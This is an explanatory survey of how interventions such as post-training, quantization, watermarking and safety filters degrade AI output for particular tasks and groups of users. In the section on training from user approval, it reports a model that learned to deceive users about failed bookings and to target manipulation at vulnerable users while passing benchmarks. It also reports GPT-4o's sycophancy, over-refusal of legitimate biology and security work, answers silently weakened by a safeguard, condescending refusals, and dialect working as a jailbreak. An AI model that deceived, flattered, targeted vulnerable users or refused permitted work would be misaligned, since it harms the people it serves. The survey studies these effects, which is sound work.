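Style has been studied less than variety. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut published stories off partway and had four versions of a larger Olmo model, from base to fully post-trained, write the rest. In the human endings of *New Yorker* stories, about 41% of sentences conveyed conflict, surprise or curiosity, compared with about 20% in the fully post-trained model's endings. The gap was only 6 or 7 points for stories from a self-publishing website and from writing workshops, because those stories were calmer and the model wrote in much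 the same way for every source. The base model's endings had too many such sentences, at about 80%.

A developer who tested only the website stories would have concluded that the model matched human writing fairly well. Li and colleagues show that post-training changes style, but they tested no poetry and had no readers judge the endings, so they don't show that readers mind the change.

### Evidence on compression

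Besides quantization, engineers can compress a model by pruning it, which means deleting some of the connections in its network. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) was an early study of what a model loses when it is pruned. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio et al., 2024) summarises the findings of that study and later work: compression worsens the unequal treatment of features that are rare in the data. Languages with little training text were therefore an obvious place to look for damage. The 2024 paper tested four multilingual models, with 8 to 103 billion parameters, in up to 23 languages. Quantization affected some languages more than others, and occasionally improved results.

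Later studies found that compression harms some languages more than others, but they differ on which languages it harms most. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025), the languages with the worst scores before compression also lost the most. Zulu and the less-resourced Indian languages fell furthest, while French and Japanese stayed close to their original scores. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026), which stored a model's numbers in 3 bits each, found the largest losses in languages with non-Latin scripts, including Japanese. The first study measured translation quality and the second measured perplexity, so a good result for a language on one measure is not enough to justify not testing that language separately.

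Quantization also reduces performance more in some subjects than in others. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) tested small models and reports average losses of 7.5% in chemistry and physics and 5.6% in mathematics, with smaller losses in the social sciences and similar subjects. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance in Bangla fell more on reasoning tests than on a reading test in all three model families. Errors that build up over several steps could explain both results. So could a loss of knowledge, since a reading test supplies the necessary facts and a chemistry test usually does not.

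Other studies found little or no harm from some compression methods. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that compression did not disproportionately reduce its performance in other languages. However, the study used no native speakers, who might have noticed unnatural phrasing. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two methods that store numbers in 8 bits left performance about the same, while another method did significant harm. A developer can therefore learn little about 3-bit compression from good results at 8 bits.

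### Evidence on distortionary watermarks

Early tests of red–green watermarks gave very different results. *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) found that one such scheme caused no perceivable loss of quality on natural-language tasks, although the watermarks it tested worked poorly on code. *WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested four watermarks on nine tasks, with each watermark strong enough that about 95% of marked texts could be detected. With Meta's Llama 2 chat model, scores fell by 24% to 72% on short factual questions, by 50% to 69% on summaries, and by at least 98% on open-ended instructions.

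The last figure comes from an AI judge that compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. Llama 2's win rate fell from 54.7% to about 1%. A model whose answers are always slightly worse can lose every comparison, so this drop does not mean that the answers were 98% less useful.

Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, criticise the WaterBench settings as fairly arbitrary. For each level of detectability, they looked for the settings that disturbed the model's text least. They then measured how much of the model's advantage over random guessing was lost. If guessing scores 50% and the model scores 80%, losing 10% of that advantage lowers the model's score to 77%. With three watermarks and three models of about 7 billion parameters, typical losses were 10–20% in classification, about 7% in multiple choice, 10–15% in short answers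 and 5–15% in longer ones such as translations.

In classification, the worst case was a loss of 100%. A classification prompt often ends with the same word every time, such as "Answer:", so schemes that use the preceding token to choose the green words make the same words green for every question. If "yes" is green and "no" is red, the watermark pushes every answer towards "yes". Ajith and colleagues calculate that, for one model and one set of yes-or-no questions, a randomly chosen key has a 19% chance of reducing accuracy to that of guessing. This matches the chance that a particular label is green and the other is red when a quarter of all words are green (0.25 × 0.75). An average over keys hides this effect, but a customer whose classifier was affected would get the bad result on every question until the provider changed the key. The multiple-choice options in these tests averaged 17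 or 34 words, which was long enough for green and red words to balance out.

Watermarking seemed to harm stronger models slightly less. Ajith and colleagues found that one watermark reduced performance by an average of 8% for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and 6% for one with 13 billion. But on one of the two reading tests the loss grew from 14% to 19%, so the lower average combines tasks where the loss shrank with at least one where it grew.

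A few words can also determine whether a model helps or refuses. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, asked models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). With a red–green watermark, refusals rose by 14.2% in Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, barely changed in two other models, and fell by 7.0% in Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, which also gave slightly more unsafe answers. Generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the one that a separate model scored highest largely repaired the damage.

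*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that early words affect later ones. The researchers gave models a passage and asked about facts stated in it, with 1,000 pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked answers for each setting. A red–green watermark strong enough for 90% of marked texts to be detected lowered one Llama model's accuracy by 12.9 points, with the largest drops on numbers and dates. Switching the watermark off for the factual words reduced the loss to 2.4 points. The remaining loss came from changes to the surrounding words and was larger for facts that appeared later in the answer. After about 70 tokens, these changes caused more error than watermarking the factual words did.

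Both studies also found harm from watermarks that are non-distortionary in theory. Verma and colleagues report a 43.5% rise in refusals by Phi-3-Mini with Gumbel-max sampling, and Ye and colleagues a loss of 2.7 points with a SynthID-style method. As with the loss on code in Nemecek and colleagues' test, the cause could be an unlucky key or a flaw in the software. If chat software puts the same hidden markers before every answer, a single key would make the same opening words more likely each time, and the effect on refusals would not average out over prompts.

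*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) found that a strong red–green watermark made medical vocabulary less precise while hardly changing the accuracy of diagnoses. *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness* (2025) found that watermarks lowered accuracy in mathematics without significantly changing perplexity. However, the watermark in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026), designed for models that reason at length, roughly matched the accuracy of unwatermarked output on school and competition problems.

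There is much less evidence about argument. *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation Due to LLM Watermarking* (Singh and Zou, 2024) provides the closest evidence, finding that watermarks made responses less coherent and less deep. An AI judge preferred the unmarked text 67.4% of the time and the marked text 25.5%, although it rated the two equally accurate in more than half of cases. A response with depth can still be badly argued, and no human experts checked whether conclusions followed from premises.

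*Look It Up* (2026) found no such loss in product reviews and social media posts. Its AI judge rated watermarked texts about as believable as unmarked ones, or slightly more so. But the watermarked texts always used the most likely word after the watermark had adjusted the scores, while the unmarked texts were sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Because the texts differed in both watermarking and sampling method, a benefit from always choosing the most likely word could have hidden harm from the watermark.

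### A rule for choosing slices

A task is worth testing separately if the developer can define it clearly, collect enough cases of it, and say beforehand how the intervention might worsen performance on it.

The definition of a slice should depend only on the prompt, because the intervention may change the responses. For example, "prompts that ask for a poem" is a better slice than "responses that rhyme", since a change that made the model rhyme less often would also change which responses counted. Two people sorting the same prompts should mostly agree on which ones belong, and the slice should be narrow enough that everything in it is exposed to the same risk. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, compression lowered one small model's performance by 8.0% on questions written in Yoruba but only 1.0% on those in Swahili, so a single slice for African languages would have hidden the difference.

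The earlier test with 10,000 answers per version would contain only about 100 poems from each. The standard error of the difference between the versions on poems would be nearly 6 points, too large to detect a 10-point loss reliably. The developer can add more poetry prompts to the test without waiting for users to send them, and report the result for poems separately.

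## Which users to test separately

Testing by task can show which tasks an intervention harms, but not whether the harm falls on many users or a few. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who each send 100 requests a month, and a new safety filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of all requests, or 500. If it blocks requests at random, about 60% of users lose none (0.995¹⁰⁰) and hardly anyone loses more than three. But suppose the filter reacts to biology, ten of the users are biologists, and it blocks half of each biologist's requests and none of the other users'. Those ten people can barely use the chatbot, though the overall rate is still 0.5%.

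Testing biology requests separately would reveal a high rate of wrongful stops, but not whether ten people each had 50 requests wrongly stopped or 500 people each had one.

Some people, like these biologists, send almost nothing but the affected kind of request. Others use a chatbot so often that they regularly encounter a rare fault. If one answer in 200 is badly wrong, someone who asks two questions a week gets a bad answer about once every two years, while someone who asks 100 a day gets one every other day. The same answer can also hurt one person more than another. A chatbot that praises every plan does little harm to someone choosing a sofa, but it could do a lot of harm to someone who has decided to stop taking their medication.

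### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest demonstration that training can direct harm at a small group. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further, in repeated rounds, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The four settings were therapy-style conversations, a booking service whose software fails, advice on whether to try something harmful such as smoking, and political questions.

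At first, all the simulated users could be won over by harmful means. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging substance abuse, telling users that failed bookings had gone through and agreeing with extreme political views. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and behave properly with everyone else.

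Suppose the 2% approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns approval 98% of the time, but a model that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it approves of earns it every time. Training on approval therefore rewards the model for telling them apart, provided that something in the conversation shows which group a user is in. The model still learned to tell them apart when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

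Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little even when every user rewarded harmful behaviour. When 2% of users did, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did not reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

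Williams and colleagues did not test real people. They wrote the users' vulnerability into the descriptions, which may have made those users easier to recognise than vulnerable people are in practice. The largest model they trained had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But a chatbot that remembers months of conversation has more information about a user than a short description provides. An AI judge could recognise the more blatant harm when it read conversations of the kind used in training. Only the developer can run that check, because no one else has those conversations.

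### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also used thumbs ratings as a training signal, and the resulting model was sycophantic but passed the company's tests. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had judged the model's behaviour unacceptable and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The new training signal was one of several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

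The model in the simulation singled out vulnerable users, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o did. It seems to have flattered users in general, and the harm would have depended on who received the flattery. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. OpenAI has not estimated how many people the update harmed.

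OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, says that a single default cannot suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users. This is true, but letting users choose would not solve the problem, because someone in a manic episode may well prefer the version that agrees with them.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment.

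| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, and the two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Even so, each group's share of users is three to seven times its share of messages. If ChatGPT had only the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April, 0.15% would be 750,000 people. Yet if an update made replies to the messages about suicide 20 percentage points worse, the average over all messages would fall by only 0.01 points.

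Messages that show signs of psychosis or mania are hard to find in ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 out of a million messages show these signs, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 messages. Most flagged messages would then be ordinary, and a 20-point loss on the real cases would appear as a loss of less than 2 points across the flagged messages.

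For this reason, OpenAI also tests models before release on conversations chosen as likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. These percentages don't measure success in ordinary use. The standards are also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

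An average is more useful for checking that a change meant to protect a few people has not made things worse for everyone else. In 2026, OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. It found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries in everyday chats. A separate test is needed to find out whether the summaries help people at risk.

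### Filters that burden one profession

Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a smaller AI system called a classifier checks for biology tasks and passes them to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

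Dangerous and legitimate research can look alike. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier it retrained in August sent about 85% fewer biology requests to Opus 5. Students, doctors and people with everyday health questions should all benefit. But Fable 5 still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so a virologist may see no reduction at all. Anthropic says that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

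Some of these blocks are intentional, so not all of them are errors. A test can measure how much they hinder researchers, but not whether the protection justifies it. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its other models with looser safeguards, and says it is working on a way to give researchers access to its most capable models. A developer assessing a filter like this should count weaker answers as well as refusals, since a biologist whose request goes to Opus 5 may still get a reply.

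Security researchers face a similar problem. Someone checking an employer's software for weaknesses asks many of the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic uses similar classifiers for cybersecurity, but it has not said in its biology post how often they block legitimate work.

Anthropic did publish an estimate for another Fable 5 safeguard, which limits the use of Claude to develop competing models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company as expecting it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each send an average amount of traffic, the safeguard affects at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The proportion would be lower if they are unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be. As announced, the safeguard weakens the model's answers without telling the user. An organisation affected by mistake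 would see no refusals and might conclude that the model was bad at the task.

A developer also cannot assume that a new model will refuse the same requests as the last one. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined how often models refuse harmless requests when the prompt assigns them a persona from a particular social group. The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. Newer model families generally refused less, but newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more.

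### Differences by background

Models can also answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. Most studies of this effect compare users of a single, unchanged model, so they cannot show that an intervention caused a gap. Suppose accuracy is 80% for native speakers of English and 72% for other users. If an update lowers the second figure to 69%, it has harmed that group, but if both figures stay the same, the update did not cause the gap, though the gap may still be unfair. The studies are still a good guide to which groups a developer should check.

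*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) added short biographies of imaginary users to the start of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were all less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or someone who was not a native speaker of English. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models rarely refused anyone. When the researchers examined Claude's refusals, they also found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its responses to less educated users.

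These models are now old, and few people introduce themselves before asking a question. A language model wrote many of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge may be caricatures.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models respond to what users say about themselves or to how they write. They asked two newer open models to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Google's Gemma 3 failed 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was a Black man than when he said he was a white man. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which a count of outright refusals would have missed.

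Leaving out the user's stated identity seems to explain most of the drop in evasions for African American English, although Haq and Saldías also report that writing in dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that almost eliminates refusals. Gemma evaded the task 630 times for the user who said he was Black. With no stated identity, it did so 116 times when the instruction was in African American English and 95 times when it was in standard English. Instructions in Singaporean English did produce fewer evasions than standard English, with only 16.

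Other kinds of introduction matter too. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), describing a user with no connection to the subject reduced models' accuracy on a set of biomedical questions by up to 55% of its original level, while describing one with a relevant background usually raised it. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that four models gave more complex explanations to students with a higher stated income, by about 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations, in both India and the United States. Caste, race and gender mostly made no significant difference. Simpler explanations may suit some students better, but family income is a poor way to identify those students.

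*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that a user's apparent social status had small and mostly nonsignificant effects when averaged across all subjects. Within particular subjects, however, high-status users received answers that were more positive by 0.48 standard deviations and that an AI judge rated as more helpful by 0.26 standard deviations.

Users can also get worse answers because of how they write, even if they never describe themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Raising one aspect of a prompt's fluency, such as its vocabulary or organisation, by one level on a four-level scale increased the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest level to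 the highest would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Poor organisation and limited vocabulary carried over into the answers, but spelling mistakes did not.

An AI judge gave these scores, which matched human ratings only moderately well (a correlation of 0.55). Zhou and colleagues also looked only at the first reply, which a user might be able to improve by asking again. But asking again takes extra effort, and the same users would have to make that effort every time.

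Accuracy also depends on the language a user writes in. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three models in 12 languages. Accuracy approached human levels in only two of the 36 combinations of model and language, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. None of the models did best in English, and scores in Greek and Japanese were consistently low.

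Evidence from real conversations suggests that group differences may be smaller than the tests with imaginary users imply. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 conversations from people who had reported their own backgrounds. They added questions about medical care, legal rights, benefits, politics or what salary to ask for after each conversation, and compared the answers from three open models. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the other subjects, the models answered at most 2.5 questions out of 50 differently. Yet the salary advice could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

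This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the extremes among thousands of conversations will almost always be further apart than the averages of large groups. Stronger evidence comes from the researchers' statistical models, in which the topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers much better than the user's background did. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured differences in advice, not its accuracy, so their results do not rule out the accuracy gaps that other studies found.

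### A tutoring trial with uneven benefits

An intervention can also help some people much more than others. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. About half of the classrooms in each school and grade used Gemini's tutoring feature in two of four weekly lessons for eight weeks, with students working in pairs under a teacher's direction. Their scores rose by an average of 0.258 standard deviations compared with the other classrooms (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488).

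Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. For each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score, the benefit grew by 0.195. By this estimate, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The tutor therefore widened the gap between students, but the result does not show that it harmed the weaker ones, whereas struggling business owners in the Kenyan experiment were harmed.

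The results by grade are more worrying but less reliable. The estimated effect was a loss of 0.078 in Grade 7 and a gain of 0.351 in Grade 8. The loss was statistically significant, but there were only 16 Grade 7 classrooms, and standard errors based on so few can be too small. The trial found no clear differences by gender, age or reading ability. A developer who divided the students only by gender and age would have missed the clearest difference, which depended on their initial mathematics ability.

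### Defining groups without sensitive data

A developer can define many of these groups without asking users who they are. To find people whom a biology filter might harm, software can measure what share of each user's past requests concerned biology. It can also record how often someone uses the chatbot, which language they write in and how fluent their prompts are. The data should come from before the test. A biologist whose requests keep failing may stop asking about biology, so a group defined by requests sent during the test would miss some of the people harmed most.

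Groups defined by what users ask about are usually better to test than demographic groups because they more closely match how the harm occurs. Suppose 2% of women in their thirties are biologists, and a filter blocks half of the biologists' requests. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the share blocked rises by only one percentage point for all women in their thirties, but by nearly 50 points for people who mostly ask about biology.

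Demographic groups still matter when the model knows a user's background. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about users for use in later conversations, could lead the model to treat disadvantaged people differently. A developer can test for this without real users' data by sending the same prompts with different stated backgrounds to the old and new versions. To capture how people really write, it can recruit volunteers willing to report their backgrounds. One of the datasets Neplenbroek and colleagues used came from 1,500 participants in 75 countries.

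Records of behaviour can be sensitive too. The topics people discuss partly reflect their demographic group, and a label such as "shows signs of psychosis" is health information even if software inferred it from a chat. For testing effects on people with such conditions, test conversations written with clinicians are safer than labels attached to real accounts. If a developer needs real traffic, software can sort users into groups, keep only the totals and delete the labels, provided no group is so small that its total identifies someone. None of these methods will find a vulnerable person who writes like everyone else, which is one reason to release a change gradually.

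## Choosing measures that register damage to poetry, style and argument

A developer can test poetry separately and still miss the damage if the measure gives dull poems and good ones the same score. Each common measure detects only some kinds of damage.

| Measure | Damage it can register | Damage it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Failures bad enough to annoy people | Anything a user would notice only by seeing the other version | Very low, but real users bear any harm |
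| Benchmark accuracy | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers, and all damage to style | Low |
| Perplexity | Garbled or oddly worded text | Whether unusual wording is good or bad | Very low |
| Side-by-side preference | Small differences between two answers | Sameness across many answers, and faults the judges don't notice or mind | Minutes of reading per pair |
| Model judges | Ignored instructions, many factual errors | Broken metre, stock phrasing, lack of surprise | Low |
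| Expert readers | Faults of voice, imagery, form and reasoning | Sameness, unless they see many answers together | High: $7.50 to $10 per judgement in one study |
| Measures over a set of answers | Answers growing alike | Whether the answers are any good | Several answers to every prompt |

### Judging one answer, two or ten

A thumbs-up records that one user found one answer good enough. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to any poem they would score above five out of ten. If a change to the system turns a nine into a seven, the poem still gets a thumbs-up, because the user never saw the better version. Google's ratings of watermarked Gemini answers have this weakness, since no user saw both the watermarked and unwatermarked wordings. In a side-by-side comparison, the same person reads both poems and can pick the better one.

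To find out whether a model's answers have grown alike, the developer has to examine several of them together, usually by having software score how similar they are in meaning. Comparing two answers at a time won't show this, because ten copies of one good poem can each win their comparison.

Diversity scores are hard to interpret alone, but a developer comparing two versions of a system can use the old version's answers as a baseline. Both versions must answer the same prompts, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raises measured diversity.

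More variety is not always better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) measured how much the sentences within a story differed in meaning, and found that people tended to rate the more varied stories as slightly less creative. A developer should therefore measure variety and quality together. One way is to have a reader choose the best of ten poems from each of two model versions, as a careful user would with ten drafts, and then have other readers compare the two winners blind.

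### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Benchmark accuracy is easy to measure because software can check a final answer. But it doesn't reflect the text leading up to that answer, which is what people read when they want an explanation. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, by Melanie Rieff and colleagues at ETH Zurich, shows how much damage this omission can hide.

The researchers tested five watermarks on 11 language models and seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The language models answered 2,000 four-option questions from US medical licensing examinations, and the vision-language models answered 2,000 five-option questions about X-rays, pathology slides and other images. All the models had to explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. For the main comparison, the researchers aimed to make each watermark just strong enough for a detector to catch 99% of marked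 answers while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. For most models, any change in accuracy was within the margin of error.

The explanations then went to an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with no indication of which ones carried a watermark or which option was correct. The table gives the results for Phi-4-14B, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. SynthID reached 99% detection on this model only with five competitors in each match, a setting that makes it distortionary.

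| Phi-4-14B | No watermark | Distortionary SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81.4% | 78.2% |
| Correct answers with flawed reasoning | 11.4% | 26.3% |
| Invented medical terms per 100 questions | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| Real terms misused per 100 questions | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Misspelled terms per 100 questions | 0.1 | 10.7 |

With watermarking, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, while the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning more than doubled. Across the models, watermarked answers mentioned "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels and a drug called "pentaprazole" instead of pantoprazole. One answer confused how two classes of sedative work. A layperson might notice the plutonium error but would have no reason to doubt the explanation of the sedatives.

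These figures depend on the AI judge, so the researchers had a board-certified physician annotate 650 of the same samples (500 single answers and 150 pairs) without knowing which model or watermark had produced them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the physician and the judge scored 0.75 for invented terms and 0.76 for confident errors, meaning fluent reasoning from a false premise. They scored only 0.42 for misused terms, so the figures in that row of the table are less certain. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the first about as well as the physician did on these medical faults.

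A clinician also rated answers from two vision-language models as acceptable, borderline or unacceptable. With strong watermarks, the rate of harmful answers rose from about 0.27 to between 0.5 and 0.8 for Lingshu-7B, a medical model, but mostly stayed near the usual 0.12 for the general-purpose Gemma-4-31B. The ratings serve as a check that the problems the judge flagged matter to a doctor, but they are a poor estimate of how often harm occurs because each watermarked figure is based on only five answers.

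The researchers suspected that watermarks do the most damage when a model commits to an interpretation. To test this, they wrote the opening of an answer and had a vision-language model, Qwen-3-VL-32B, continue it. One question concerned a five-year-old boy who developed kidney disease after a streptococcal infection. With no opening supplied, the model chose the right biopsy image 64.0% of the time. An opening that described signs of a different disease lowered this only to 60.7%, because the model usually detected the mismatch with the boy's history. With the same opening and a watermark, accuracy fell to 43.5%. On a second question, a helpful opening raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%, and a red–green watermark lowered it to 38.0%.

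Each result comes from 200 pairs of answers with varying keys, so one unlucky key cannot explain it. But the experiment covered only three chosen questions, and the results include no watermarked answers without an opening, so the watermark might have lowered accuracy on those questions even without one. Over the full benchmark, a red–green watermark of the same strength lowered this model's accuracy only from 38.9% to 38.5%, so any damage at such moments barely showed in the average.

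The study gives less reason to worry about Gemini or Claude than its headline figures suggest. It tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and used only multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell by less than two points with every watermark, and SynthID raised its rate of flawed reasoning by only 1.2 points. SynthID's output stayed close to the quality of unmarked text until about 90% of marked answers were detectable, after which errors climbed steeply. With SynthID's non-distortionary setting of two competitors per match, Phi-4-14B scored 81.2%, compared with 81.5% without a watermark, though a detector caught only 48% of its marked answers. DipMark, another non-distortionary scheme, did raise Phi-4-14B's rate of flawed reasoning by 3.6 points, but that test used a single key.

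The harm also depends on where a provider places the watermark. Applying a strong red–green watermark to everything Qwen-3.5-27B wrote, including the usually hidden reasoning before its answer, cut its accuracy from 94.6% to 77.1%. Watermarking only the final answer left accuracy at 94.1%, and 98.8% of answers were still detectable. Doing so caused no measurable loss of reasoning quality in any of the four reasoning models in the study.

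### What perplexity can and cannot rank

Perplexity is useful for comparing strengths of one watermark on one model. Molenda, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *WaterJudge*, tried many settings of a red–green watermark on summaries and translations. Perplexity ranked the settings in nearly the same order as established automatic measures of quality, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. A model judge that compared watermarked and unmarked texts side by side had a higher correlation, about 0.99. No people rated these texts, so the figures show only that automatic measures agree with one another.

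Perplexity is much worse at predicting how harmful a change will be. In the medical study, it rose as each watermark got stronger. But Gemma-3-12B lost no accuracy after a clear rise in perplexity, while UltraMedical-70B, a medical model, lost 31 points of accuracy after a moderate rise.

Seven automatic scores were nearly useless for telling good stories from bad when Tutone and colleagues compared them with people's ratings of 100 stories by humans and 100 by AI. Most correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. Readers slightly preferred stories with lower perplexity, but a developer who used perplexity to test a lower temperature would probably see a better score even as the model's poems became more predictable.

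*New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* also trained simple classifiers to tell watermarked text from unwatermarked, with moderate success. Such a classifier can reveal that a change has altered the text, which is useful when every other measure shows no difference, but someone still has to read the text to find out whether it got worse.

### Expert and general readers

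Research on poetry was an early sign that untrained readers and literary critics want different things. In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, non-experts trying to tell GPT-3.5's poems from human ones were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025). *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares studies of this kind, in which lay readers often prefer the AI's work, even to Shakespeare's, with others in which experts consistently favour human texts. The two groups of studies also used different writers, so the comparison alone cannot show that expertise caused the disagreement.

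Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) removed most of that problem in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* by having both kinds of reader judge the same material. Writers from leading US creative writing programmes and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers with creative writing training and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 blind choices between a human passage and an AI one. In one condition, the models worked from instructions and sample excerpts. In the other, the researchers first trained GPT-4o further on an author's complete works. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's passage. The first two rows are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

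| AI text and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions only: closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Further training: better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Further training: closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

In the first row, general readers and trained readers disagree about which text is better. A developer who asked only general readers would have concluded that ordinary AI prose was slightly better than trained writers' work. Once the models were trained further on the authors' books, the trained readers preferred the AI text too, so they had no fixed objection to text by an AI. The models date from 2024, and the trained readers were also the writers, although none judged their own work.

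Trained readers also agreed with one another more about writing quality. In the first condition, their agreement was 0.41, compared with 0.08 among general readers, which is barely above chance. A large enough general panel can still detect an average preference, but its verdict on any particular pair is unreliable.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons judges gave in a closely related experiment. General readers mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often chose the passage that was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax. If an intervention made prose smoother and more generic, general readers might well report an improvement and experts a loss.

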